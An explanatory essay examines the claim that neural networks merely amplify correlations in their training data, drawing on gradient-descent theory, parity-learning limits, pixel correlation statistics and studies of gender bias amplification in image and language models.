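# Whether neural networks merely amplify and repeat correlations in their training data

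## The claim and what is needed to test it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Engineers collect many examples and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs fit them, instead of writing down rules for telling a cat from a dog or continuing an English sentence. Such networks sort photographs, predict the shapes of proteins and, as large language models, write text and computer code. Critics have long held that a neural network is only a correlation amplifier, meaning that it picks up correlations in its training data and repeats them, sometimes more strongly than they occurred there, and must therefore fail wherever the data offer no precedent.

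### Training

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or codes that stand for words) and puts out other numbers. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The network's output is written f(x; w), where x is the input and w is all the weights together. A large language model has billions of weights. A network's weights start out random, so at first its output is noise.

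Training needs a score. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For N training examples, with inputs xᵢ and desired outputs yᵢ, it is the average

L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the error on a single example. Gradient descent makes this number smaller in many little steps. At each step the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly (the gradient, ∇L) and shifts every weight a short way downhill:

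w ← w − η ∇L(w),

with η as the step size. Take a network with one weight, f(x) = wx, and a single example in which x = 2 and the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2(wx − y)x = −16, so with η = 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the error to 5.76. A few more steps bring w close to 3. Real training does the same with billions of weights and a small random batch of examples at each step.

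Nothing in this arithmetic refers to cats or grammar. Once the engineers have chosen the layout of the network and the form of the loss, facts about cats can affect the weights only through the examples. The critics are right about this, and most of the dispute is about what follows from it.

A language model is trained to predict the next word. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if p was a half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each token actually follows each context. The network can't store a table of these frequencies, because the table would be too large. With a vocabulary of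 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nearly every passage of ordinary length is new to the network, so it has to produce probabilities for contexts that have no count.

A language model that has had only this training is a base model. Companies usually then apply reward training, a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces answers to a question, and a person, a second model or an automatic checker scores them. The weights change so that the rewarded answers become more likely. In the simplest version, the change is proportional to R ∇log p(answer), where R is the reward. The model is now learning from its own outputs, and the scores rate those outputs without supplying the right answer, so it is less clear than before what counts as "training data".

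The training distribution is the process or population from which the training examples came. Test examples are in-distribution if they come from it too, and out-of-distribution if they do not. Suppose a network learns addition from sums of two numbers below 1,000. There are a million such pairs, and an experimenter might hold back a random tenth of them for testing. These sums are new to the network but in-distribution. Sums of five-digit numbers are out-of-distribution, as are sums written in Roman numerals, which differ even more from the training data. Test examples can therefore differ from the training data in different ways and to different degrees. For a model trained on a large part of the web, it can be hard to say what is out-of-distribution at all, which is one reason so many of the informative experiments use small networks and artificial tasks.

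### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Hilary Putnam stated the claim plainly in an interview printed in *Speaking Minds* (1995). The learning algorithm, he said, finds correlations between the variables it receives, and it cannot learn anything that "cannot be expressed in terms of correlations between given variables". He drew on Steven Pinker and Alan Prince, whose *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) criticised a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. English verbs fall into classes that form the past in different ways, and Putnam took Pinker to have shown that a network could not learn this division even in principle, because it is not simply a correlation among the inputs.

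*Ring* and *wring* sound alike, but the past tense of one is *rang* and of the other *wrung*. A network that receives only the sound of a verb cannot choose between them, and neither can a person who hears only the sound. The input lacks the necessary information, and no change of learning method would supply it. Putnam's statement is a criticism of networks in particular only if the given variables together determine things that the algorithm still cannot find. Even then, much depends on the word "given", because a network with several layers computes new variables from the ones it receives. The replies to Putnam began with this point.

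Judea Pearl reached a similar conclusion from statistics. He won the Turing Award in computer science in 2011, largely for a method that lets computers reason from observed symptoms to their probable cause. In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said that the achievements of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, amount to fitting a curve to data. Fitting a curve means choosing the constants in a formula so that its graph runs close to a set of measured points. This is an exact description of gradient descent, with the weights as the constants.

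In the same conversation, Pearl said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. He objected that some questions, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes, need a model of causes, and that one cannot answer them from associations, however skilfully one handles the data. For all other questions, calling what a network does "curve fitting" leaves open what kind of fit it has found. A curve that passes through ten points may be the law that produced them, or it may be a squiggle that is useless anywhere between them.

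The best-known version of the claim is about language models only. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the harms of building ever larger models: their environmental impact and financial cost, their huge and poorly documented datasets, and fluent text that can mislead readers. The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a short passage that describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has observed in its training data, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine and without any reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a language model does usually pick each next token by a weighted random draw.

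The passage also says that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world or in any model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio (2026), who reads these sentences sympathetically in *🎯🦜*, finds some easier to accept than others. He agrees about intent. He allows that the text may rest on a model of a closed world, made up of the training corpus and the way people talk in it, which differs from the state of our world. He has the most trouble with the denial about the reader, because a whole industry tunes these models to an imagined reader, partly through reward training on human judgements. The reason the paper gives for its claims is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio notes the easy rebuttal, that much of the web consists of people doing just that, and answers that the data preserve the form of such exchanges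 but lose the intent behind them.

Experiments on prediction will not settle whether a program can have communicative intent, because that depends on what one requires for meaning something. Two other parts of the passage can be tested. "Stitching together" observed sequences is a claim about where the output comes from, which researchers can check by comparing outputs with training text. The denial of any model of the world becomes testable once "world model" is defined, for instance as an internal representation of the state and rules of the process that produced the data, which the network uses to make its predictions. Salvaggio's closed world of the corpus might count as a world model under that definition, though that is not what knowing about the world would mean to him or in the paper.

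By 2025 the phrase "stochastic parrot" was so widely used that Bender, Costello and colleagues devoted an interview article to its effect on popular and educational discussion. Two coauthors of the original paper restated the phrase's scope in 2026. In March, Margaret Mitchell, who appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", denied in the title of a post that AI is a stochastic parrot. She explains that the term was for language models and does not cover the larger "AI systems" that contain them. She adds that language models are not designed to repeat text verbatim. In her account, they draw on learned representations and parrot smaller spans of text, depending on whether each span is a probable continuation of what came before. She defends the phrase as a guard against inferring a human-like mind from fluent language.

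Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, followed in May with a page of "frequently unasked questions" about the phrase. Earlier in the year, Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had treated language models as one of many unrelated technologies that share a marketing term, alongside programs that calculate protein shapes or good moves in Go. Several of those other programs are also neural networks, so for her a claim about parrots is not a claim about neural networks in general. Her February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), gives her reason for singling out language models, which is that they are trained to predict strings and their only input is form, that is, the marks without what the marks are about. She illustrates this with a thought experiment that she and Alexander Koller published in 2020, about an octopus that has access only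 to the form of a language. They argue that the octopus can learn only patterns in form.

Bender's octopus is assumed to be intelligent, so its limit comes from its input and would apply to any learner, whereas Putnam located the limit in the learning algorithm. If Bender is right, a better learning method would not help a text-only model, but pictures or contact with the world might. If Putnam is right, richer input would help only to the extent that what the model had to learn was already a correlation among the new variables.

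Mitchell's distinction between a language model and an AI system also needs care. A search tool or a calculator is outside the model, but reward training changes the model's own weights, so a description that fits a base model may not fit the same network after that training.

### The claim as an argument

Put together, the criticism comes to something like this:

1. Training gives a network nothing but correlations among given variables.
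2. A system that has only correlations can only store them or strengthen them.
3. Cases unlike the training data require something more.

So networks fail on such cases.

None of the critics put the argument in quite this form. Putnam's remark is close to the first premise, and the image of stitching is close to the second. Pearl argues for the third premise for questions about causes. The conclusion follows if "correlation" means the same thing throughout, but I think most versions of the argument go wrong by changing its meaning.

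In the strict sense, correlation is the tendency of two measured quantities to rise and fall together. If the argument uses this sense, the second premise is fairly plausible, because a list of which pairs of quantities move together gives little basis for dealing with anything new. But the first premise then means that gradient descent can detect only such pairwise tendencies, which is a mathematical claim that needs proof. In the wider sense, correlation is statistical dependence, which is any relation by which knowing some variables changes the probabilities of others, including relations visible only when several variables are taken together. In this sense, the first premise is hard to deny for a network that learns from a fixed set of examples. The second premise becomes harder to defend, because a rule also leaves a statistical dependence in the data. In a table of correct sums, the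 probability that the answer is 42, given that the two numbers are 17 and 25, is exactly 1. A network that memorized the table and a network that learned to add would both have learned from that dependence, and their answers would differ only on sums missing from the table.

The claim that networks merely amplify and repeat correlations can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, everything a network learns comes from statistical dependence in its data. This is nearly trivial, since it is also true of a statistician with a spreadsheet, and it leaves open how deep the learned regularities are and how widely they apply. It still has some force when the data come from passive observation and the question is about an intervention, which was Pearl's point.

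On the strong reading, networks learn only crude regularities, which may be shallow (a texture that usually goes with the label "cat"), pairwise (one input variable that tends to go with one output) or verbatim (a stored passage). Experiments can test this reading, and people need it to conclude that networks will break down on unfamiliar cases.

### What would count against the strong reading

Success on cases where every poor regularity gives the wrong answer or none would count against the claim. In the addition example, a network that had merely stored its training sums could at best respond to a held-back pair by repeating the answer to the most similar stored pair. For 517 + 246, it might retrieve 517 + 245 and answer 762, which is close but wrong. A network that gets nearly all the held-back sums exactly right is doing something else. If it still fails on five-digit numbers, it has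 learned more than a table but less than the general rule.

To test the claim convincingly, an experimenter has to know what was in the training data, or she cannot say that a case is new. She also has to find the superficial cues and remove them or, better, arrange the test so that they point to wrong answers. It helps to give the same questions to a simple program that can use only these cues. If it does as well as the network, the questions were too easy. If the network is small enough, she can also work out what its internal activity represents, change that activity, and see whether the output changes to match.

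These precautions are older than computers. At the start of the twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. He stopped tapping in response to small, unintended movements by the questioner, and he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws on the case in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that AI researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring what machines can do, and should borrow from psychologists who study babies and animals, whose abilities also have to be inferred from behaviour.

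The strong reading is a claim about what networks *can* learn, so a single well-controlled success is enough to refute it as a general statement. A network that relies on a superficial cue is much weaker evidence for the claim, because another network, or the same one trained differently, might not. But one success by a small network on an artificial task is little evidence of how often large commercial models do the same, and for anyone who has to rely on such models, how often they succeed matters more than whether they can.

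To test the strong reading, researchers must specify how a test case is new before they look at the result. It might be an unseen pair of numbers, a longer sum, or a symbol absent from training. Otherwise, whenever a network succeeds on a new case, a defender can say that the case must have resembled the training data after all. Without an independent measure of resemblance, no result could refute the claim.

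## Correlation and what gradient descent can detect

The argument above starts from the premise that training gives a network only correlations among given variables. In the strict sense of correlation, this is a claim about what gradient descent can learn from examples, and it can be checked against the formula for the gradient, which is short.

### Correlation and dependence

For two quantities x and y, the correlation coefficient is

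r = (E[xy] − E[x]E[y]) / (σₓσᵧ),

where E stands for the average over the training distribution, and σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations, which measure how widely each quantity varies. The top of the fraction is the covariance, which is negative if one quantity tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing by the standard deviations puts r between −1 and 1. If x and y each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, r is simply E[xy].

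A higher-order correlation involves three or more quantities at once, as in the average E[x₁x₂x₃]. Such an average can differ from zero merely because some of the quantities are correlated in pairs or have nonzero means. Statisticians therefore subtract the lower-order contributions and call the remainder a cumulant.

Statistical dependence is broader than correlation. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x², then x completely determines y, but their correlation coefficient r is 0 because y is as large for negative x as for positive x. A learner that could detect only correlations between single inputs and the answer would miss this relationship.

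### What the gradient contains

Take the squared loss, averaged over the whole training distribution:

L(w) = ½ E[(f(x; w) − y)²].

Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

∇L = E[(f − y)∇f] = E[f ∇f] − E[y ∇f].

Here ∇f, which depends on the input x, lists how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly. The term E[f ∇f] does not contain the labels y (the desired outputs), so a programmer could compute it from unlabelled inputs. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) points out that all the information about the target is in the other term, E[y ∇f].

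That term contains one number for each weight: the average product of the label and some function of the input. If the labels average zero, this number is the covariance of the label and that function, so apart from scaling it is a correlation in the strict sense. In the one-weight network f(x) = wx, the function is x, so training responds to the average of xy.

The loss for language models has the same property. Let tₖ be 1 if token k came next and 0 otherwise. The loss −log p is then −Σ tₖ log pₖ, and the token that came next affects the average gradient only through the averaged products E[tₖ ∇log pₖ].

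Theorists have turned this into a model of learning. In a correlational statistical query, the learner chooses a function h(x) and receives the average E[h(x)y] to within a tolerance τ, instead of individual examples. Nader Bshouty and Vitaly Feldman defined this restriction in 2002, according to the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020). In the older and more general statistical query model, the learner may ask for the average of any function of x and y. One example of a correlational learner, given in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), is gradient descent on the average squared loss with a little noise in the gradients. Zhao's monograph on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), still uses the correlational model to derive limits on what training can achieve.

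So training follows correlations in an exact sense. But the quantities that correlate with the label are the entries of ∇f. The network computes these from all the inputs together, so Putnam's "given variables" are only the starting point, and the entries change as the weights change.

### A variable that the data did not list

The smallest example has two independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label y = x₁x₂. The label is +1 if the inputs agree and −1 if they differ. Neither input correlates with the label, since E[x₁y] = E[x₁²x₂] = E[x₂] = 0, and the same holds for x₂. We can add a hidden unit (one between the inputs and the output) that computes h = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

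| x₁ | x₂ | y | h | h × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.5. Since y averages zero, this is the covariance of h and y, and the correlation coefficient is about 0.58. A second unit, max(0, −x₁ − x₂), is positive only when both inputs are −1. Adding the two units and subtracting 1 gives y in all four rows, so a network with two hidden units can represent the rule exactly.

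The network doesn't need to start with the right unit. Suppose a hidden unit starts as max(0, 0.9x₁ + 0.3x₂), with a small positive output weight. It is active only when x₁ = +1, where the label y equals x₂. The label term of the gradient is therefore positive for the second weight and zero for the first. (The term without labels is negligible as long as the output weight is small.) Gradient descent raises the second weight until it equals the first, and the unit becomes a multiple of max(0, x₁ + x₂). The input x₂ is uncorrelated with the label over all the data, but perfectly correlated with it in the half that activates the unit.

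A network without hidden units has no such half, and Putnam's sentence is true of it. Its output is a weighted sum of x₁, x₂ and a constant, and all three label terms are zero, so if its weights start at zero, they stay there.

Psychologists who modelled learning with neural networks replied to Putnam in 1999. They accepted that earlier training helps with a new input only if that input activates some of the same units as the earlier ones, because training changes the weights of particular units. But they argued that this overlap can arise in internal representations, which training itself shapes, even if there is none in the raw input. In the example, the inputs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) have no value in common, but a unit in the next layer that adds the two hidden units receives 2 from both, so what it learns about one applies to the other. The class of an English verb could also be a variable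 of this kind, provided that the inputs determine it.

When labels are ±1 and equally common, any dependence of the label on the inputs is also a correlation between the label and some function of the inputs. Let m(x) be the average label among cases with input x. Then E[y m(x)] = E[m(x)²], which is above zero unless the label is independent of the inputs. A learner that uses only correlations can therefore find any such dependence in principle. Whether a network finds it in practice depends on whether the network can compute a suitable function and whether the correlations during training are large enough to detect.

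*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works across many layers. It shows that the expected squared loss depends only on the mean and variance of the outputs within each class, so any higher-order difference between classes has to become a difference in means or covariances before the last layer. The non-linear function in each unit converts it. In the example, both inputs average zero in either class, and the classes differ only in whether x₁ and x₂ move together or in opposition. The hidden unit turns this into a difference in averages, with h averaging 1 if y = +1 and 0 if y = −1.

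The psychologists' reply shows that useful internal variables can arise, but for some simple rules, training does not find them.

### Parity

The product rule extends to n input bits, each +1 or −1 at random. The label is the product of the bits in some subset S that the learner does not know. It is +1 if the number of −1s in the subset is even and −1 if it is odd, which is why mathematicians call the rule a parity. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, counting the empty one.

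Two different parities are uncorrelated because their product is the parity of the bits in exactly one of the two subsets, which averages zero. The parities are therefore like perpendicular axes in a space with 2ⁿ dimensions. Any function g(x) whose square averages 1 is like an arrow of length 1 in that space. Its correlations with the parities are the arrow's coordinates, so the squares of these correlations add up to 1.

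With 30 bits, about 1.07 billion parities share this total of 1. At most 10,000 of them can have a correlation of 0.01 or more with g, whatever g is. A typical correlation is about 1/33,000. Because the error in an average over N examples is about 1/√N, a learner would need roughly a billion examples to detect it. At the start of training, each entry of the gradient is the label's correlation with one fixed function, so nearly every parity produces nearly the same first step.

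Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) tested this in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. They picked a random subset of the bits and trained a network to compute its parity. The network had one hidden layer with ten times as many units as input bits, which is enough to represent the parity of any subset. Accuracy after a given number of training steps fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing within any reasonable training time.

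They also proved a bound that holds for any network design. Let H be a set of possible targets that are uncorrelated with one another, and let G² be an upper bound on the average squared length of ∇f at the current weights. If the target is picked at random from H, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/|H|. For parities this is G²/2ⁿ. A deeper or wider network may have a larger G, but it can't offset the factor of 2ⁿ unless it is exponentially large.

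The data contain enough information to identify the subset. With the bits written as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation, modulo 2, in n unknowns that specify which bits belong to the subset. Gaussian elimination can find the subset from slightly more than n examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to the random choice of the subset. A suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of *all* the bits.

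This is the strongest mathematical support for the critics. Some dependences are complete and easy to state, yet gradient descent that relies on averages will not find them in any practical time. The obstacle is that the correlations are too small at the start of training, and making them larger or not relying on averages can overcome it.

### Ways round the limit

There are far fewer possible subsets if the subset is small. Fifty bits have only 19,600 subsets of three, compared with about 10¹⁵ subsets of any size. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that various ordinary networks learn the parity of k bits out of n in n^O(k) steps. The exponent grows with k, and the number of steps is close to the lower bound for any method that uses statistical queries.

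In their experiments, accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then rose suddenly. Their analysis shows that the average gradient is slightly different for the weights of relevant and irrelevant bits, and that each step enlarges the difference before it shows in the loss. This rules out the possibility that the network was trying subsets at random until it found the right one. Gradient descent does amplify a weak correlation here, and the network learns the exact rule as a result.

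A rule may also let the learner find its inputs one at a time. In y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, for example, x₁ correlates with the label by itself. Once a unit follows x₁, the learner needs only one more input, x₂, to find x₁x₂, and then only x₃ to find x₁x₂x₃. If the label is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the learner must find all three inputs at once. *SGD learning on neural networks* calls the number of new inputs that a learner must discover at once the leap of the rule. In the paper's bound for correlational learners, the number of queries grows as the number of inputs raised to the power of the leap.

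People can also supply the intermediate steps. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind current language models. They proved that, without intermediate answers, any gradient method of finite precision needs a great many updates to learn a parity of k bits from a finite sample. When they included the intermediate parities in the loss and gave the model the correct result of each step before it had to produce the next, one gradient update was enough.

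Intermediate results help so much because they let the learner search for fewer bits at a time. To find x₁x₂x₃x₄ directly, the learner has to identify four bits at once. If the training data also contain the value of x₁x₂, it has to find only two, and there are just n(n − 1)/2 pairs. This requires someone to know the intermediate answers. Kim and Suzuki managed without giving the model the correct result at each step, but they then needed additional data that the model used to check its own intermediate steps.

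Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen the same contrast with images. Each of their examples was a set of k small images of a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped upwards. They trained one network on this label alone and a second on the direction of each line as well. The second network learned much faster, although it trained for only 2,500 steps and the first trained for 20,000. As k grew, the first network stopped making any progress.

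Everything above concerns averages over the whole distribution. Practical training departs from this, at least partly, because each step uses only a batch of examples. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) considered batches of one. The gradient from one example is (f − y)∇f at that example, and the update can write the example itself into the weights. Later computations inside the network can then work on the stored examples as any other program would. Abbe and Sandon proved that a network of moderate size, trained by single-example gradient descent, can learn whatever an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity, with almost the same accuracy.

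The result depends on the starting weights, which Abbe and Sandon choose carefully so that training carries out the other algorithm step by step. The weights do not depend on the rule to be learned, but no engineer starts from anything like them, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to do so. Still, the theorem means that nobody can prove a general limit on gradient descent without further assumptions about batches, noise or starting weights. Abbe and Sandon also prove that, with large batches and some noise, training can efficiently learn products of k randomly chosen bits only if k stays constant as n grows.

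The two cases differ in whether an individual example still affects the gradient after averaging. In a batch of b examples, each one contributes about 1/b to the average gradient. If the computer rounds gradients more coarsely than that, the contribution disappears. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) made this exact. If bρ is below 1/8, where ρ is the size of the rounding, gradient descent can imitate any method that learns from examples, again with a specially built network. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², it can do no more than a learner with statistical queries. For a batch of 1,000, a rounding of 1/8,192, or about 13 binary digits, is fine enough to meet the first condition.

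Ordinary training also goes beyond correlations by using the same examples more than once. Lee and colleagues explain this effect, which Yatin Dandi and colleagues described earlier in 2024, with a single unit and a single example. The first step changes the weights by an amount proportional to yx. On the second step the unit receives the same x, so its weighted input now depends on y, and the gradient contains y inside a non-linear function. Averaged over the data, such steps depend on quantities like E[y²x], which no correlational query returns.

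Reusing batches can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Lee and colleagues study labels that depend on d inputs through one unknown weighted sum, followed by an unknown polynomial. For these rules, the correlational bound suggests that training needs about d^(p/2) examples, where p is the degree of the first polynomial in a standard series that correlates with the label. If d is 1,000 and p is 4, that is a million examples, constants aside. They prove that a two-layer network that reuses its batches needs a number only slightly more than proportional to d, whatever p is. Their proof trains the layers one at a time and uses activation functions (the fixed non-linear functions in the units) that suit the problem. But they also trained an ordinary network on a rule with p = 3. It reached a low error with roughly d examples when it reused them, but made no progress with fresh examples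 at each step, even with a number on the order of d².

This trick doesn't help with parity. A parity label is always +1 or −1, so any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label. Transforming the label therefore yields no new information.

Newer work still uses the correlational model. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) gives a lower bound for the same type of weighted-sum rule when inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The proof again builds a large family of functions that hardly correlate with one another. The paper warns that the error in a correlational query may be adversarial, as if an opponent chose it, whereas the error in real training comes from random sampling. Lee and colleagues make the same point. Such bounds therefore do not strictly apply to training on a finite set of examples.

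### Correlations among pixels

How often real tasks resemble parity is an empirical question. In a random parity, any group of bits that leaves out one member of the subset carries no information about the label, so training has no partial correlations to start from. In photographs, by contrast, neighbouring pixels tend to be similarly bright, edges continue for some distance, and much of this structure carries information about what is in the picture.

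In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, the philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that image classifiers succeed because images have correlations of many orders and training finds them. Their central concept is the N-point correlation function from physics, which gives the average product of the values at N points in a fixed arrangement. Physicists need it for materials such as a mixture of a conductor and an insulator, where heat flow depends on how the two are arranged as well as on their proportions. On their account, correlations between pairs of pixels are enough to tell whether two points belong to the same object, but telling a dog from a cat requires correlations among three or more pixels.

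Together with the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, they tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They converted the images to pure black and white. For each digit, they computed how often two pixels a given distance and direction apart are both white, then how often a third pixel, at a fixed offset from the first, is also white. The digits, for example sevens and fours, are visibly easier to tell apart in the plots for three pixels than in the plots for two.

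This shows that the information is in the images, but not that a network uses it. The comparison also makes pairs look less informative than they are. The calculation averages over all positions in the image, so it keeps the distance between two white pixels but loses their location, which a network does receive. Fischer and colleagues kept the positions and found that classification of the same digits relies largely on the means and covariances that pass from layer to layer, while the first layer also extracts some higher-order correlations.

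Batterman and Woodward base their account of what networks do during training on experiments by Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt, who trained networks on altered copies of a set of small photographs. The copies matched the means and covariances of the originals, and some also included higher-order cumulants. The results suggest that networks use means and covariances early in training and higher-order cumulants later. Batterman and Woodward call this evidence somewhat preliminary.

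By their account, neural networks should also have trouble with data that lack the structure of images, such as tables, where neighbouring columns may be unrelated. In comparisons from 2022, methods based on decision trees did better than neural networks on tabular data.

If the account is right, it is evidence against the strong reading, at least in its pairwise form, because a classifier that depends on many pixels at once has learned more than which single pixel goes with which label. It supports the weak reading almost by definition, because Batterman and Woodward set no upper limit on N. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, the averages for all groups of pixels, up to all 784, determine the probability of every possible image. Without a limit on N, saying that the network learns N-point correlations only means that it learns from statistical dependence. The claim is more informative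 if one specifies the order in advance. Fischer and colleagues did this with an artificial dataset whose classes differ only in correlations of third and higher order, and traced how the first layer turns these into differences that later layers can use.

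## Amplification, when output is more skewed than the data

In the parity experiments, gradient descent enlarged a weak correlation until the network had learned the exact rule. Critics who describe a network as an amplifier usually mean a fault that researchers call bias amplification, in which an association in the training data is stronger in the model's outputs.

### From data to probabilities to answers

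Suppose that 66% of the people cooking in a set of training photographs are women. Write d for that share, p for the average probability that the trained model gives to "woman" on new photographs of cooks, and q for the share of those photographs on which it answers "woman". Then

q − d = (p − d) + (q − p).

p − d depends on what the network learned, while q − p depends on the decision rule, the step that turns probabilities into an answer. Engineers can change this rule without changing the network's weights.

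If nothing in the photographs indicates the cook's gender, a calibrated model gives "woman" a probability of 0.66 for each one, so p = d. A program that samples its answer from these probabilities outputs "woman" 66% of the time. A program that always picks the most likely answer outputs "woman" 100% of the time, even though the network has learned the right frequency. Picking the most likely answer is also right more often, on 66% of the photographs compared with about 55% (0.66² + 0.34²) for sampling.

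*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves, for one family of classifiers, that amplification can occur even when a classifier makes as few errors as the available information allows. It occurs when the features of an example separate the classes less well than the base rate does, and removing it would reduce accuracy.

The cooking figure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They used photographs labelled with an activity and with who or what plays each role in it. After they dropped activities that people don't perform, such as wagging, 212 verbs and about 60,000 photographs remained. Their program scored every combination of activity and participants and returned the one with the highest score. Women were 66% of the cooks in the training photographs and 84% in the program's answers for unseen ones. On average, a verb's association with its more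 common gender grew by 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for verbs that were already more than 70% one gender. In a second task, recognising 66 kinds of object in pictures that contain a man or a woman, the average growth was 3.6 points. More than half of the verbs showed no amplification.

A mixture of clear and unclear photographs would be enough to produce the cooking result. If 47% of the photographs clearly showed the cook's gender and the rest gave no clue, a model that picked the most likely answer for each would reach 0.47 × 66% + 53% = 84%.

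Zhao and colleagues then changed how answers were selected, without changing the trained model. They required the gender ratio for each activity, over the whole test set, to stay within 5 points of the training ratio. Average amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. This doesn't prove that the decision rule caused the amplification, because a constraint on the answers can also offset a skew in the model's probabilities.

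Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, identified two problems with the measure. First, it combines amplification in two directions. A program may label a man as a woman because he is cooking, or label a woman as cooking because she is a woman, and both errors raise the same number. Second, it ignores base rates. If 70% of the people in a dataset are men but only 60% of those doing an activity are, the activity is associated with women, yet the measure counts it as leaning towards men. Wang and Russakovsky's replacement measures each direction separately and accounts for base rates.

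In current models that report their probabilities, researchers can directly measure how much of the amplification comes from the decision rule. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six "decision models", language models that return a probability for each option so that other software can act on the top one. In one test, the models had to say who had written a child's phrase that contained no gender cue. Cloudflare's model, clef-flash, gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 against "boy", but picked "girl" in 89% of the cases where its top answer was one of the two. When a question did not give enough information to tell which of two people fitted a gender stereotype, Perplexity's model gave the stereotyped person an average probability of 0.65, but picked that person in 81% of the cases where its top answer named someone.

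The makers of these models advise customers to act only on confident answers. Havinga found that this removes many unsupported answers but tends to make the remaining ones more skewed. With IBM's model, the stereotyped share of the answers to the ambiguous questions rose from 76% to 85%. With a small model from Liquid AI, it fell from 72% to 67%.

### What to compare the output with

Havinga's figures give p and q but not d, because the training data of most commercial models are secret. Even when the data are public, it is easy to compare the output with the wrong part of them.

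Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions and whose training images and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations they sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned it. They also generated 500 images with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]". An automatic classifier judged the gender of the person shown. For each occupation, amplification was

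A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. The average was 12.57 percentage points. For engineers, the share of women fell from 25% in training to 10% in the output.

But the prompts did not mention gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. People who write captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, captions specified gender for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Among the images of engineers with captions that did not mention gender, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

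| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions without gender words | 2.05 |

When a caption says "female mechanic", using it as the prompt makes the match almost trivial, so 2.05 is the more informative of the last two figures. It is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in training and the other in the output, so their averages cover only occupations that leaned the same way in both.

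Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the model accurately reproducing a more specific pattern in its training data, the gender of engineers in images whose captions do not mention gender. This counts against the pairwise version of the critics' claim, in which a network links the word "engineer" with men and exaggerates the link. The skew is still a problem for someone who types a short prompt and gets men in nine of ten pictures.

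Most studies from 2025 and 2026 compare outputs with labour statistics rather than with the training data. This comparison alone can't show whether a model amplified a skew, because the training data may already differ from the workforce. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that 48% of American scientists are women, while the image generators it tested showed women in 1–18% of their pictures of scientists. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of that gap was already in the training images.

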